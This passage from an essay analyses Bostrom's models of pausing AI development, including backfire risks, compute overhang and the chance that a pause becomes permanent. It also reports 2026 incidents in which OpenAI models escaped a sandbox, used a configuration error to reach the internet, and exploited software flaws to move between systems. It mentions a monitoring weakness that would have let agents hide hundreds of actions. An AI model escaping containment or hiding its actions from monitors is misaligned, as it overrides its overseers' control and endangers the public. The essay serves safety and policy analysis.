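Bostrom's confidence in the windfall also has a weak point, because a superintelligent system that could escape during testing would make the pre-deployment pause itself dangerous. If holding such a system carried a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, the best pause in the earlier table would last only 3.6 months. If the chance were much higher, the safest time to pause would be before anyone had built the system. Both sides therefore need to know how well developers can contain a system more capable than themselves, and the answer could settle whether to pause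 early or late in development.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom's models assume that one person can choose the date of superintelligence. In practice, governments and companies would have to bring about a pause, and he lists more than a dozen ways they could make things worse.

A pause that comes too early may look pointless, and people may then refuse a later one that would help more. Developers may move to countries that take less care, or continue in secret. If a ban exempts national security, armed forces will do more of the work, with less public oversight. During a pause, existing models remain dangerous, and people go without the help that better AI might have given.

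Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, leaving developers with a stock of unused computing power when it ends. If the amount available for training doubled in each year of a five-year pause, the first training run afterwards could be 32 times as large as the last one before it. Society would then face a sudden jump in capability without having lived with the systems in between. As in the earlier catch-up case, the added risk depends on ζ, the exponent that describes how strongly the hazard responds to speed.

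Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause might never end because leaders could keep deciding that today is too soon. He compares this to a swimmer who always puts off entering cold water for another minute. His own models avoid this problem because research lowers the risk during the pause, so the remaining wait shrinks. A forum commenter suggested that they share it, since if the best wait is three years now, it would still be three years a year later. A committee whose members care mostly about their own time in office might keep extending the pause in this way.

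The risk that a good pause becomes permanent can cancel its benefit. At a hazard of 2 percent, the 1.3-year pause raises the chance of success from 80 to 87 percent. If a permanent ban counted as failure, the pause would do more harm than good if it had more than about an 8 percent chance of becoming permanent. An older online post, *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, gives a rough guess of between 1 and 10 percent for the chance that the world stops and stays stopped, if AI of roughly human ability is not too hard to build. Counting a permanent ban as total failure is too harsh, because at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year humanity would have centuries in which to change its mind.

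One forum critic answered the list point by point, arguing that a pause might have been premature in 2023 but would hardly be so in 2026. He said that several items describe a pause that fails, and that the possibility of failure does not make acceleration safer. In his view, a proper agreement would also cover chips and algorithms, so no stock of computing power would build up. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without world tyranny, and he saw no reason large data centres would be harder to control. He also asked why better AI would reduce the danger when nobody knows how to align it.

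Much of this is persuasive, but it defends an ideal pause. Bostrom is concerned with the pauses governments are likely to agree on, which may have exemptions and weak inspection. A pause that slows careful developers but not others can put a less careful developer in the lead, which is worse than no pause.

Which of these dangers apply depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to work on safety, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, military takeover and indefinite extension. A worldwide ban stops developers from moving elsewhere, but it also means that no country can continue AI development if the ban turns out to be a mistake. He sees more promise in a limited deal between the United States and China to suspend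 large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its strongest models twice in 2026, both times after a model got past its security controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

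The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause covered internal use of the frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and restarted on 1 October.

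The stage at which these pauses came depends on the danger being considered. For hacking, they were pre-deployment pauses, because the developer already had models that could break into other systems and used the time to study them and repair its defences. For superintelligence, they were early pauses, in Bostrom's Phase 1, because nobody yet had a system ready to become superintelligent.

At a hazard of 2 percent a year, OpenAI's 11-day pause adds only about 0.06 percentage points of risk. Even at the rate of risk reduction Bostrom assumes for 2a, it would lower a deployment risk of 20 percent only to about 19.3 percent. OpenAI probably gained less than that on alignment, because it spent the pause mainly on containment. Better containment does not change what a model tries to do, but it makes a longer pause with a more dangerous system safer, and Bostrom's plan depends on that.

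It is less clear whether the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published on 22 October. In a pilot earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. When the developer alone judges whether it is safe to resume, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a pause ended because the problems were fixed or because it had become too expensive.

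Some developers showed restraint at release instead. Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. Both steps delay the start of the late stage, when nobody can recall a model. They give defenders time to prepare while researchers continue to study the system, so they are closer to "slow to berth" than a halt in training is.

Competition limits how long any one company can pause. Bostrom estimated the leading developer's advantage at a few months, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. A developer that used a four-month lead to pause would get through stage 2a, when research is fastest, and barely begin 2b. At Bostrom's rates, that would lower a deployment risk of 20 percent to about 14 percent. Lowering it to 10.5 percent would take another year, which a company would have only if its rivals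 also paused.
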